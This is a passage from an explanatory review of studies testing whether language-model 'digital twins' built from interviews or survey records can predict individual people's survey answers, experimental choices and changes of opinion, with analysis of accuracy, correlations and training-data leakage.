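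Some of the implied answers are close to certain. A man who says "I've been on disability for about 17 years" almost surely has no supervisor at work. Others are less certain, such as one participant's view of the death penalty, which was predicted from her description of herself as very liberal. That guess is reasonable, but it relies on her political group, which a demographic simulation can also use.

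The interviews contained or implied answers to about 70 percent of the questions about facts, behavior and how people see themselves, compared with 26 percent of those about political attitudes and 24 percent of those about social and moral attitudes. For 67 questions, none of the 200 participants had given an outright answer. Interview simulations had their largest advantage over survey simulations on the questions that participants had most often answered in the interview. Survey simulations did better on attitudes, where they could use answers to other attitude questions. To predict someone's view of premarital sex, for instance, a simulation could use that person's view of sex between teenagers.

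Every scored question was held out, but some go beyond the source data only in a narrow sense. Finding an answer stated in a long interview transcript is closer to reading comprehension, and working out that a disabled man has no supervisor is only a short step further. Interview simulations were still about 5 points more accurate than demographic ones on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor readily implied. Since their overall lead was 9 points, their lead on the other questions must be around 15 points, or three times as large, and those questions account for roughly two thirds of the total benefit.

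Even the 5 points need some caution. The same model judged the transcripts and produced the simulations, and when it marked a question as "neither", the transcript may still have contained clues that it used but couldn't cite. A person's vocabulary, or the general tone of their complaints, could be enough to shift a guess. Park and colleagues conclude that retrieval and inference don't explain the whole benefit, and say they do not yet know what explains the rest.

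Long interviews contain a lot of repetition. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, and the correlation on personality fell from 0.83 to 0.80. With a fifth of the material, the simulations kept about three quarters of their lead over demographic simulations. But random deletion leaves fragments from every part of the conversation, and someone's politics or religion tends to come up more than once, so a 24-minute interview about a single subject might not do as well.

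### Predicting experiments from questionnaires

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a harder test in *Twin-2K-500* by using target questions that were less like the source data. They paid 2,058 Americans to complete four rounds of questionnaires, which took nearly two and a half hours in total. Of the 500 questions in the first three rounds, 412 became source data: demographics, 19 personality tests, tests of reasoning and knowledge, and measures of economic preferences such as patience and aversion to risk. The other 88 were held out. These came from 16 classic experiments on how people judge and decide, and from a shopping task in which participants said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. Participants answered these 88 questions again in the fourth round, two to four weeks later.

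With all 412 answers in the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini had an accuracy of 71.7 percent, measured by distance on questions with numerical answers. Participants' retest accuracy was 81.7 percent, so the simulations reached about 88 percent of it. The interview simulations' similar result on the General Social Survey was further above random guessing, which reaches only 44 percent there. Here, random guessing scored 59.2 percent, which is 72 percent of the retest figure. Ahn and colleagues found that the average human answer was more accurate than the simulations on 49 of the questions.

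Toubia and colleagues tried a dozen versions of their simulation with different models, prompt formats and summaries, and accuracy ranged only from 67.9 to 71.9 percent. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on 500 training samples gave 69.6 percent, slightly worse than putting the answers in the prompt. If poor prompt design were limiting accuracy, one of these changes would probably have made a larger difference.

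Some errors show what a model can miss about a person even when it has 412 of their answers. In one task, participants saw a misleadingly high or low number before estimating how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Their estimates moved toward the number they had seen, but 98.8 percent of the simulations gave the correct answer, 54. The source data included each person's results on knowledge tests, but the model did not use them to predict that a particular person wouldn't know the answer. On an opinion question, about 45 percent of participants supported increasing deportations, while 74 percent of their simulations opposed it.

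### Predicting one part of a questionnaire from another

Kinzinger and Hartmann tested simulations on questions even closer to the source data. They took 949 questions from the 2023 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, set aside 38 on demographics, and randomly split the rest into 728 for source data and 183 for testing. They then simulated 500 participants with three open models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3). They varied the amount and format of the source data and whether the model reasoned before answering, which produced 60 versions of the simulation and more than two million answers.

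In the German panel, Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, at 78.8 percent, and Qwen 3 had the highest per-question correlation, at 0.59. That correlation is about three times the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues found on their 19 new studies. The German simulations, which used small models that run on a single graphics processor, were therefore much better at telling people apart.

The questions probably explain much of this result. Because they were split at random, nearly every topic in the test also appears in the source data. Most of the test questions ask about circumstances, such as migration, housing, work and income, and only about seven of the 183 concern attitudes, values or personality. The model can often deduce one circumstance from others. For example, someone's age and pension income can indicate that they no longer work. Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the panel's questions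 reveal more about individuals than personality and reasoning tests do, which fits this explanation. It would be a mistake to expect the same simulations to reach a correlation of 0.59 on opinions about immigration policy, for example.

The study also measured accuracy without any information about the person. Qwen 3 scored 65 to 66 percent with an empty profile, 70.6 percent with demographics and 76.2 percent with all the source data. The most accurate version of Gemma 4 scored 74.8 percent with demographics alone, and 728 further answers added only 4 points. Those answers improved the correlation more, from 0.36 to 0.50. The study used a single wave of the panel, so there is no retest from which to estimate how much higher either model could have scored.

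The source data helped most on the questions that the empty profile got wrong. Going from demographics to the full source data added 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and 2.2 points on the easiest third, where the common answer was usually right anyway. Adding only a little data did not reliably help. The best version of Gemma 4 dropped from 74.8 to 70.5 percent when the first 182 answers were added to the demographics, then recovered as more were added.

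### Similar accuracy, weak correlations

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated Toubia and colleagues' test on the Twin-2K-500 tasks with six other models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, and got much the same result. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, so the best model was about as accurate as GPT-4.1-mini. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. The correlations within each person's set of answers were much higher, as one would expect if the models' predictions mainly reflected which answers are common.

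The same pattern appeared in COVID-Dynamic, a study that surveyed Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. On one of its summer surveys, accuracy was mostly between 75 and 80 percent, and the correlations across people were again lower than those within a person.

Zhang and Ma also checked whether simulated answers to a personality questionnaire are related to each other in the way real answers are. A personality score is an average over several statements, and psychologists trust it partly because the answers to those statements are related in a known pattern. With the 44-statement questionnaire, none of the models fully reproduced the strength of these relationships, whatever source data they had. More than half of the statements differed, often because the simulated answers were more strongly related than the human ones. A simulation can therefore match a person's openness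 score through a different combination of answers. This may not matter much to someone who only needs the score, but it matters to a researcher who wants to develop or shorten a questionnaire using simulated respondents.

Part of the error is easy to correct. Zhang and Ma used real answers from a small sample of participants to estimate the simulations' average error on each statement, then subtracted it. This nearly eliminated the errors in average trait scores. It had little effect on the correlations across people, because shifting everyone's answer by the same amount doesn't help distinguish one person from another.

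### Amount and relevance

The studies seem to disagree about what makes source data useful. Kinzinger and Hartmann concluded that a simulation's quality depends on the total amount of data. Adding the questions with the most varied answers first worked no better than adding questions at random, though they had expected those questions to distinguish people best. Zhang and Ma found the opposite for personality. They compared seven kinds of source data, and a subset chosen for its correlation with the personality traits did nearly as well as all the data together, and sometimes better.

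The two findings are compatible. How much people's answers to a question vary has little to do with whether that question is relevant to another. When a builder doesn't know what a simulation will have to answer, adding more material at random raises the chance of including something relevant. A smaller selection can work just as well if the builder knows the target in advance. The random deletions by Park and colleagues also fit this account, because they reduced the material on every topic without removing any topic entirely.

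Zhang and Ma also provide the clearest case of irrelevant material. For 702 participants in COVID-Dynamic, one version of the simulation predicted each person's answers to a 60-statement personality questionnaire using only what they had written about their memories of the pandemic. These were personal accounts in the participants' own words, much like parts of an interview, but they gave the least accurate predictions of any kind of source data tried on that questionnaire.

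## What happens when the questions come from entirely new studies?

In the tests described so far, the held-out questions came from the same surveys as the source data or from textbook experiments. Someone who pays for a simulation usually wants to ask it something new. Peng and colleagues tested simulations on new questions in their 19 studies. Their paper appeared in *Science Advances* in September 2026, with the same main figures as the 2025 preprint.

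### Nineteen studies on one panel

Twenty-three researchers, nearly all at Columbia University, designed studies on subjects they knew, including hidden fees, luxury goods, hiring algorithms, online privacy and news sharing. Some studies followed established designs and others were new. Between April and June 2025, the team invited the people who had already answered the more than 500 questions in Twin-2K-500, and 1,784 took part, each in seven or eight studies on average. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

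GPT-4.1 then took every survey in each participant's place. Peng and colleagues gave it a prompt containing the person's full record of earlier answers (about 30,000 tokens), followed by the new survey with the answers left blank. They instructed the model to stay consistent with the record and to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases." If a study showed different versions of a question to different people, each simulation got the version its participant saw. The simulations got text descriptions in place of photographs.

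A few of the questions were not new. One study used a questionnaire about minimalism, the preference for owning few things, that participants had also filled in for the source data four and a half months earlier, so the model had access to their earlier answers. If this affected the overall results, it made the simulations look slightly better than they were.

The team preregistered the studies, their outcomes and correlation as the main measure. It later added the accuracy measure, the comparisons with simpler simulations and the trials of other models. This left the team some freedom to choose comparisons after seeing the data. However, the headline figures are simple averages over nearly all the outcomes, and anyone can recompute them from the public data.

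### Small gains from a long record

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Per-question correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.748 means the average prediction is about 1.5 points off. With no information about the person, the average error is 1.6 points, so the full record brought predictions less than a tenth of a point closer to people's answers. Its advantage over demographics alone could easily be due to chance.

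Including the record improved the correlation across people more, raising the average from 0.080 to 0.197. With the record, the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes and clearly distinguishable from zero for 97. Peng and colleagues compare the average of 0.197 with the correlation between height and intelligence. Simulations with no personal information could reach 0.080 because people in different experimental groups saw different versions of some questions, and the model responded to those differences. Part of the 0.197 may therefore reflect the version of the question instead of the person.

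Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average answer, then measured how much personal information improved the simulations. With the model's randomness turned off, the simulations explained 0.10 percent of the remaining variance with no personal information, 2.19 percent with 14 demographic traits and 4.44 percent with the full record. Adding several hundred answers about a person to the demographics roughly doubled the variance explained, but both figures are very low.

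Inconsistent human answers can't account for much of the shortfall. The participants answered these questions only once, but if their answers were as stable as the ones they repeated in Twin-2K-500, correcting for inconsistency would raise the observed 0.197 only to about 0.25.

### Why the correlation rose and accuracy barely did

Predictions can rank people more accurately without getting any closer to their answers, as with the two people who rated their lack of control. Weak clues in people's records move predictions in the right direction slightly more often than not, which raises the correlation, but they also move many predictions away from the real answers or too far past them.

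A short calculation shows how strong the clue has to be. Let *r* be the correlation between simulated and real answers to a question, and let *b* be the spread (standard deviation) of the simulated answers divided by the spread of the real ones. Compared with predicting the simulations' average for everybody, individual predictions change the average squared error by

change = b² − 2br

in units of the variance of people's answers. The error falls only if *b* is less than twice *r*. With the randomness turned off, the average correlation in the 19 studies was 0.232, so the simulated answers should spread less than 0.46 times as widely as the real ones. Ahn and colleagues found a typical ratio of 0.63. With these values, the formula gives an increase of about 0.10, which means that the differences between the predictions add error instead of removing it.

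This calculation is rough because it combines averages from many questions and uses squared errors, while the published accuracy uses absolute errors. But it does explain how simulated people can vary too little to resemble a real population and still vary more than the model's information about them justifies. A builder could make the predictions more accurate by moving them closer to the average, but this would make the simulations even more alike.

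The mean simulated answer also differed from the mean human answer, by 0.352 standard deviations on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues point out that a random sample of about ten people would estimate the average answer about as well. The number is closer to eight, because the squared error of a sample's average is the variance divided by the sample size.

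### Other models and shorter prompts

The main results come from one model with its default settings, so Peng and colleagues checked whether a different setup would have done better. They got their best result by setting GPT-4.1's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. This gave an accuracy of 0.752 and a correlation of 0.232. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, a DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly improve the results. All of these models date from 2025, and later models may perform differently.

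A prompt that summarized the answers in about 3,000 tokens, a tenth of the original length, did about as well as the full record. For example, it replaced the 44 answers to the personality questionnaire with five trait scores and their percentile ranks. The summary saves money, and its success suggests that the model made little use of the extra detail in the full record when answering the new questions.

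Ahn and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers. The typical spread of the simulated answers rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, so the simulated people differed from one another almost as much as real people do. But the share of variance that the model recovered from people's particular reactions to particular questions fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percent. The average answers also became less accurate, missing the human averages by 20.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.6 before. A realistic amount of variety is therefore not evidence that each simulation resembles the person it is based on.

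Peng and colleagues also tested Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. It was more accurate than the original Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1. They suggest several reasons, including that Centaur was trained on single questions, while these surveys had many, and that it had never learned to use a description of a person. Their trial is therefore weak evidence about whether a model trained on both human choices and personal records would do better.

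### Better and worse subjects

In a preregistered analysis, the team labeled each outcome and estimated how each label related to the correlation across people, holding the other labels constant. The correlation was higher for outcomes that involved thinking and reasoning, people's dealings with technology, or response scales. It was also relatively high for some social matters, such as conflict, cooperation and judgments of other people. It was lower for political outcomes, and also when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, when people had to rate something as good or bad, or when the wording varied between participants.

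The result for politics seems to contradict Ahn and colleagues' finding that simulations did best on policy questions. But only 12 of the 164 outcomes were political, and they covered matters such as what people thought of someone who donates to both parties. Knowing that Denise votes Republican helps more in predicting her view of a Republican policy than her view of such a donor. Because the labels overlap and there were only 19 studies, the differences between subject areas are better treated as leads for further research than as a guide to where simulations are safe to use.

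In the study of luxury goods, each participant chose one of six sweaters. When a person chose a women's sweater, the simulation also chose a women's sweater 86 percent of the time, and for men's sweaters the figure was 85 percent. But agreement on the exact sweater was weak, with a kappa of 0.17 (kappa is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement). The record includes the person's sex, but it probably contains little information about whether they prefer a tie belt or fur trim.

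Simulations of people's views on privacy ranked advertising practices much as the participants did overall, but their individual scores barely correlated with those of the people they simulated. For ratings of an idea's creativity, the correlation wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. In another study, participants reported their fathers' education, which the 14 demographic traits in the source data do not cover. Almost all the simulations made the same plausible guess, that the father had only completed high school, and nothing in their answers marked it as a guess.

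### Famous experiments and unfamiliar ones

Two of the tasks concerned the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. Six hundred participants and their simulations completed both. The first task used the exact text of a well-known 2003 study on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. Half the participants read that they were donors unless they opted out, and the other half read that they were not donors unless they signed up. The second task used the same design for electricity, with either a green supplier or a cheaper one as the default.

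In the organ donation task, 88 percent of the simulations chose to be donors when that was the default. The overall averages imply that only about 54 percent did so when it wasn't, assuming the two groups were equal in size. Among the real participants, the corresponding figures were 61 and about 57 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the electricity task, the participants showed a clear default effect, but the simulations showed no statistically significant one.

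The simulations reproduced the published result of the organ donation study even though the people they represented did not behave that way. The source data can't easily explain this. The likely cause is leakage from the model's training text, because the study is a standard example in writing about behavioral economics and the model has almost certainly learned its result.

The contrast is less clear than it seems. The journal article calls the electricity design unpublished, but the preprint's supplement describes it as a slightly adapted version of an existing green-energy scenario, with new company names. The comparison is therefore between a very famous text and a less famous one with altered details. It also covers only one pair of tasks, and organ donation differs from electricity in many other ways.

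Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people become more selective about sharing news if they first think about accuracy. Peng and colleagues repeated that design with 1,003 participants and different headlines, eight true and eight false, all on entertaining subjects. Some participants first judged whether other headlines were accurate, and others first said whether they thought it important to share only accurate content. These steps increased people's preference for sharing true over false headlines by 0.05 and 0.03 points on a six-point scale, which could be chance. In the simulations, the increases were 0.61 and 0.44 points.

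The headlines were different, so the model couldn't have copied the responses to them from the original study. It seems to have recognized the situation and produced the result expected from the literature. Rewriting the test material does not remove this kind of leakage, so it is harder to prevent.

Still, the simulations did not reproduce every famous effect. In a third study, 501 participants chose between printers, televisions or phone plans invented for the study. Under the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when a clearly worse alternative to it is added. The participants showed this effect, but the simulations did not. The effect appears in many marketing textbooks, so exposure to a finding isn't always enough for a model to reproduce it in new material.

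These results make it hard to validate simulations with famous experiments. A simulation can match the expected effect from memory, and it will still produce that effect when the participants don't show it, as with organ donation. A researcher who has no human data for comparison will then mistake this for a successful replication. Toubia and colleagues' held-out tasks came largely from classic experiments, so success on them is weak evidence about how the same simulations would respond to a new design.

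Simulations can also reproduce an effect without predicting individuals well. The most convincing default effect in the simulated data was in the organ donation task, where the simulations matched 58 percent of people's choices. Predicting "donor" for everyone would have been right about as often, since about 59 percent of the participants chose to be donors. In the electricity task, the simulations missed the effect but still matched 69 percent of choices.

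### Whether experts can tell in advance

If experienced researchers could tell where simulations go wrong, they could avoid using them in those cases. To test whether they can, Peng and colleagues surveyed 68 people, whom they describe as primarily scholars and managers, though 20 were students. The respondents read about five of the experiments, including the electricity task, and saw the average human and simulated answers in the control group. They then predicted both averages for the treatment group.

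The 95 percent confidence interval of the respondents' predictions contained the real effect of the treatment in all five experiments for humans, but in only two for simulations. Their errors, measured relative to the correct answer, were also about seven percentage points smaller for humans, which is a moderate difference. The confidence intervals describe the group's average prediction, so individual respondents may have been far off even about humans. But the respondents had studied or worked with people for years, which gave them an advantage in predicting human behavior. They had no comparable experience with simulations, and plausible results from a simulation could easily mislead them.

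### Attempts to do better

Other teams can use the public data to test improvements on the same people and questions. Ahn and colleagues scored 23 released versions of the simulations, which differed in prompt, settings, model and how much information the model was given. GPT-4.1 with the full record and a temperature of zero was still the best, and asking the model to reason step by step did not improve on it.

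Higher correlations from other data sets do not necessarily show progress. Kinzinger and Hartmann, for example, used test questions that resembled the source data, and nobody has shown that their method would do better on the 19 new studies. Ana Stojanov's 2026 study of simulations matched to survey participants may be a closer comparison. Ahn and colleagues report that its average correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on the information in the prompt.

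In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulations could reduce the number of people a study needs. They used the released Twin-2K-500 predictions, then tried six models on a second data set that favors simulations because people's party identity bears directly on its questions. Researchers can collect real answers from a small group and use them to correct simulated answers from a larger one. In the simplest version of this method, the fraction of human participants saved is at most the square of the correlation between simulated and real answers. In a study of 1,000 people, a correlation of 0.197 would therefore save at most about 39. Ahn and colleagues cite a median correlation of only 0.028 from this work, which would save fewer than one person, while the German panel's best correlation, 0.59, would save at most about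 350.

Another approach is to train a model on people's answers in many experiments and hope that it learns something general about how people differ. SocSci210 allows a direct test because its creators trained their models on 170 of its 210 social science experiments and held out the other 40. Ahn and colleagues ran the released models on both sets and measured how much of people's deviations from the average answer the models explained. The model trained to imitate people's answers explained 7.57 percent in the studies it had trained on, but only 0.73 percent in the new ones. A second version, trained to prefer people's real answers over alternatives, explained 3.65 percent in the training studies and 1.83 percent in the new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.77 percent in the new studies.

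## Does the simulation follow the person to another subject, a new event or a change of mind?

The new studies by Peng and colleagues differed from the source data in subject, wording and type of task at once, so we can't tell from their weak results which difference mattered most. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested a change of subject separately in *HugAgent*. They interviewed the same people about three policies, then had models answer questions about one policy using an interview about another. They also tested whether a model can predict how a person's opinion responds to new information, which earlier work on simulated individuals had mostly not tested.

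### Interviews about three policies

The team recruited more than 120 participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and kept 54 after quality checks. The policies were universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning changes that allow denser housing. In a questionnaire, participants gave their position on each policy from 1 to 10 and rated from 1 to 5 how much various reasons mattered to them. They also rated hypothetical versions of the policies. A chatbot then interviewed them, collecting 8 to 20 question-and-answer pairs per policy. During the interview, it updated a map of how each person connected their reasons and used the map to choose follow-up questions.

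The first task was to infer a current belief. One participant said of surveillance cameras that people will oppose a system they can't trust, that safety is the priority, and that trust takes time to build. The model had to predict whether this person thought more accurate and reliable technology would increase or reduce support for cameras. The remark about trust suggests an increase, so the model needed to find it and draw a short inference.

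The second task was to predict the person's view under new conditions. In the paper's example, footage is kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. The participant answered 8 out of 10 and, as reasons, rated privacy 4 out of 5 and freedom only 1. The model had to predict these ratings from the interview, which contained none of them.

In Li and colleagues' second task, which they call belief updating, the participants only imagined the new conditions and reported what they would think. People may be poor judges of how their own views would change. Someone who says that a two-day limit would win them over might feel no different when the city council adopts one.

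### Beliefs and updates

The best models were right about current beliefs 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for participants who answered again two weeks later. The best model on updates, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 68.6 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for the participants.

Always giving the majority answer was right 65.8 percent of the time on beliefs and 58.2 percent on updates. The best models closed 62 percent of the gap between the majority answer and people's own consistency on beliefs, but only 38 percent on updates. Several models, including GPT-5-mini, were less than one percentage point better than the majority answer on updates. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

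The scoring on updates was also lenient. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale, so any prediction from 6 to 10 counted for the participant who answered 8. Random guessing scored 43.1 percent under this rule.

The 58.2 percent figure is a little doubtful. Li and colleagues report that the majority answer was off by 2.54 points on average, after converting everything to a five-point scale. But if 58.2 percent of the predictions were off by at most one point, the average error could be no more than about 2.3, even if all the others were off by the maximum of four. The two figures probably come from different calculations. The models' average errors were mostly between 1.2 and 1.4 points, clearly better than the 1.88 for random guessing.

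The human figures come from only 13 people. Eighteen participants took the second test, but the team dropped five because their demographic answers didn't match the first round. The 95 percent confidence interval for updates runs from 80.9 to 90.4 percent, which is still well above the best model. For beliefs, the interval starts at 80.0 percent, so the models may be only a few points short of human consistency.

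### Swapping the interviews

Li and colleagues tested what information the models used from an interview by replacing it with a different one. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Information | Current beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own material on the same subject | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's interview on another subject | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
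| Majority answer, no model | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Random guessing, no model | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

An interview on another subject was no more useful for inferring a person's beliefs than a list of demographic traits. For predicting how those beliefs would change, it kept about a fifth of the benefit of an interview on the same subject, but this only brought GPT-4o to about the level of random guessing. A long interview about someone's views on healthcare may therefore be almost no help in predicting their views on zoning.

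In another test, the model received an interview on the right subject, surveillance cameras, but from a different participant. Accuracy on updates fell to 39.3 percent, about the same as with demographics alone. The benefit therefore came from what the particular person had said, rather than from having any detailed conversation about the subject.

Li and colleagues conclude from the two swaps that the models match a question to similar material in the interview and do not reason from a consistent picture of the person. Suppose Denise says in the healthcare interview that she stopped trusting large institutions after a long fight with an insurer. A friend who heard this might guess she would be wary of a police camera network. A model that only matches the question to statements about cameras would not make that inference.

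The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. The healthcare interviews may have contained little that would help anyone predict views on zoning. Ahn and colleagues found that most of the stable difference between people is specific to individual questions, so even a perfect understanding of Denise's general character might not transfer very far. Li and colleagues suggest in their theoretical section that how similarly a person reasons about two subjects may limit how well a model can transfer between them. Comparing GPT-4o with human readers could help settle the question. If the readers predicted zoning views from the healthcare interviews better than GPT-4o did, the interviews must have contained information that the model failed to use.

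One result does favor the authors' explanation. When the open model Qwen2.5-32B used surveillance interviews to predict updates on zoning, its accuracy fell from 62.3 to 24.8 percent, far below the 43.1 percent that random guessing averaged across the three subjects. The model could have ignored the irrelevant interviews and made generic guesses, so a score this low suggests that it wrongly applied remarks about cameras to housing. But GPT-4o also scored below random guessing when given only demographics, so some of the loss may come from poor generic guesses.

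Under either explanation, someone building a simulation needs an interview that covers the subjects the simulation will be asked about, because length and detail don't make up for a missing subject.

### Noticing that a view will change

Li and colleagues test separately whether the model correctly judges that a person's view will change at all (change detection) and whether it gets the direction right (direction inference). On healthcare, GPT-4o scored 49 percent on detection and 89 percent on direction. The retested participants scored 80 and 97 percent, but there were so few of them that the interval around the 80 percent runs from 62 to 98.

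The paper combines the two parts into a single score called directional accuracy. Its published numbers match this weighting:

directional accuracy = 0.3 × change detection + 0.7 × direction inference

For GPT-4o on healthcare, this gives 0.3 × 49.4 + 0.7 × 88.9, or 77 percent. The combined score looks fairly good because the part GPT-4o handled well has more than twice the weight of the part it handled badly. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest overall directional accuracy at 83 percent, close to the participants' 89 percent, but only 61 percent of its predicted ratings were within the lenient tolerance.

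Predicting the direction of a change may also require little knowledge of the person. A shorter storage period for surveillance footage will make cameras more acceptable to most people who care about it. The part specific to Denise is whether she cares enough to change her answer. According to Li and colleagues, the models mostly erred by leaving people's views unchanged. Qwen2.5-32B did this even more than GPT-4o and scored only 33 percent on detection.

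This is a serious weakness in a simulation used to test a message or a policy change, because the purpose is to find out who would respond. If the simulated people rarely change their minds, the test will underestimate the effect of anything that does change real people's minds. The results could still look plausible, because the models usually get the direction of change right.

### Why longer interviews did not help

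More source data did not clearly improve accuracy when Li and colleagues varied how much of each interview the models received, starting with five question-and-answer pairs. With the full interview, accuracy on current beliefs rose 5.2 points from 71.1 percent, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. Accuracy on updates started at 66.2 percent and never moved by more than a point.

The results for individual participants were similar. For one model, Qwen-plus, interview length made no difference to predicted updates in 43 percent of the combinations of participant and subject. The full interview was the single best length for only 2 of the 54 participants on each subject.

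An experiment with 23 participants' interviews about surveillance helps explain this. When the researchers kept the first seven exchanges and replaced the rest with exchanges about the weather, the model's predictions were as good as before or slightly better. Removing the first seven made them much worse. People seem to have given their decisive reasons early and then elaborated on them. On surveillance and healthcare, the longer interviews also made the model more confident in its wrong predictions.

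Selecting the relevant passages automatically did not solve the problem either. In one version, software chose the five pairs whose words best matched the question. With only those pairs, the model reached 51.9 percent on updates, compared with 60.0 percent when it also received the full interview. On current beliefs the difference was only about two points. People often state a belief in words similar to the question, so a search can find it, but the remark that explains why someone would change their mind may share no words with the new information. For instance, Denise's story about a neighbor whom the police wrongly accused could determine how she reacts to a limit on storing footage, even if she never mentioned storage.

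These findings cover three political subjects on which people tend to have reasons ready. Li and colleagues warn that low-stakes matters, personal relationships or consumer choices may work differently. Participants may also have made their reasoning sound neater than it was when a chatbot asked them to explain it. If so, the models were predicting answers from an incomplete account of the reasoning behind them.

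### New events

A real event adds another difficulty, because the model needs information about it. A simulation depends on two dates, the end of its source data and the end of the model's training text. If Denise gave her interview in 2024 and the training text runs into 2026, that text may cover what has happened since the interview, but not what she thought of it. If the event is more recent than both dates, someone has to describe it in the prompt.

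Most tests of this kind come from polling and compare totals rather than individual answers. The Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) examined whether simulated respondents could reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. It concludes that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One of its chapters, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and that nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions.

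These findings about groups also imply errors about individuals. Suppose 75 percent of the real Republicans in a poll support a measure, but 95 percent of their simulations do. At least a fifth of the simulated answers must then be wrong, and most of the errors will concern people who disagree with their party. If Denise is one of them, a simulation that relies mainly on her party will miss the opinion that sets her apart. How often this happens will depend on the profile, since a long interview is more likely than a list of traits to reveal such a disagreement.

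Pew separately examined "timely and topical" questions, on which leakage from published polls is less likely to help a model. Pollsters have reason to hope that simulations can handle such questions, because few people still answer surveys. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, and that Gallup has begun researching digital twins. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially if simulations do badly.

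An election is a cleaner test of a new event because text written before it can't contain the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated survey data with the outcomes of 14 races. The simulations' typical error in the margin between the two main parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. This measure squares each error before averaging, so with only 14 races, one or two large misses could account for the difference.

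Even a perfect election forecast would be weak evidence about individual voters. Most people vote for the party they usually support, so a simulation can predict Denise's vote from her being a Republican, without using anything that happened during the campaign. The campaign matters for the minority who switch parties or stay home, and errors in predicting what they do can cancel out in the total.

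### Months and years

The same cancellation makes it hard to test whether simulations follow people over longer periods. Suppose 1,000 people say whether they support a tariff, and two years later 90 supporters have become opponents and 60 opponents have become supporters. A simulation that repeats everyone's old answer is right for 850 people, or 85 percent, and its estimate of total support is off by only three percentage points, but it misses all 150 changes. High accuracy on a later survey is therefore no evidence that a simulation can predict a change of mind.

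A better test compares changes directly. Researchers would subtract each person's earlier answer from their later one, do the same for the simulation, and check whether the two differences are related across people. The difficulty is that inconsistent answers also look like changes:

observed change = real change + later noise − earlier noise

When researchers compare a person's answers from two rounds, the noise from both rounds adds up. In the Twin-2K-500 answers that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, noise made up 38.8 percent of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean. If a later round had just as much noise, unrelated to the noise in the first, the noise variance in the difference between rounds would equal 77.6 percent of the variance in one round. Real changes would have to vary as much as this combined noise to account for half the variance in the observed differences. Researchers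 can reduce this problem by combining several questions on the same subject, or by asking twice within a few weeks to estimate the noise before they return a year later.

Existing studies don't clearly show whether a simulation follows a person's change of mind. Park and colleagues waited only two weeks, so their second round mostly captures inconsistency in people's answers rather than changes of mind. Jia and colleagues left a longer gap, but their target questions came from one-off surveys, so they had no earlier answers to the same questions. A wrong prediction could therefore mean either that the person had changed or that the simulation had never been right.

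Data already exist for testing whether a simulation follows a person through such changes. COVID-Dynamic, which Zhang and Ma used, followed the same Americans through a period when many people's circumstances and opinions changed. The German Socio-Economic Panel surveys the same households every year, although Kinzinger and Hartmann used only its 2023 wave. A researcher could build simulations of participants from one wave, tell each simulation about a job loss or divorce recorded in the next, and compare its new answers with the participant's.

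Such a test would need a carefully worded prompt. Peng and colleagues instructed their model to stay consistent with the person's record, which is reasonable when the record is recent and the question is new. But if Denise has lost her job since the record was made, the same instruction encourages the model to repeat her old views. The models in HugAgent already tended to repeat people's old views without that instruction.

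## Do simulations predict choices as well as opinions?

Nearly all the tests so far compared simulations with what people say about their opinions, their personality or how they would react. Park and colleagues also had the 1,052 participants in their interview study make decisions about money in five short economic games. The prompted simulations predicted these decisions about as well as a fixed guess, regardless of how much source data they had.

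### Five games for real money

In the dictator game, a participant divides $5 with a stranger who has no say. The trust game has two roles, each counted as one of the five games. The first player gets $3 and can send any part of it to the second. The researchers triple whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. The first player gains by sending money only if the second returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

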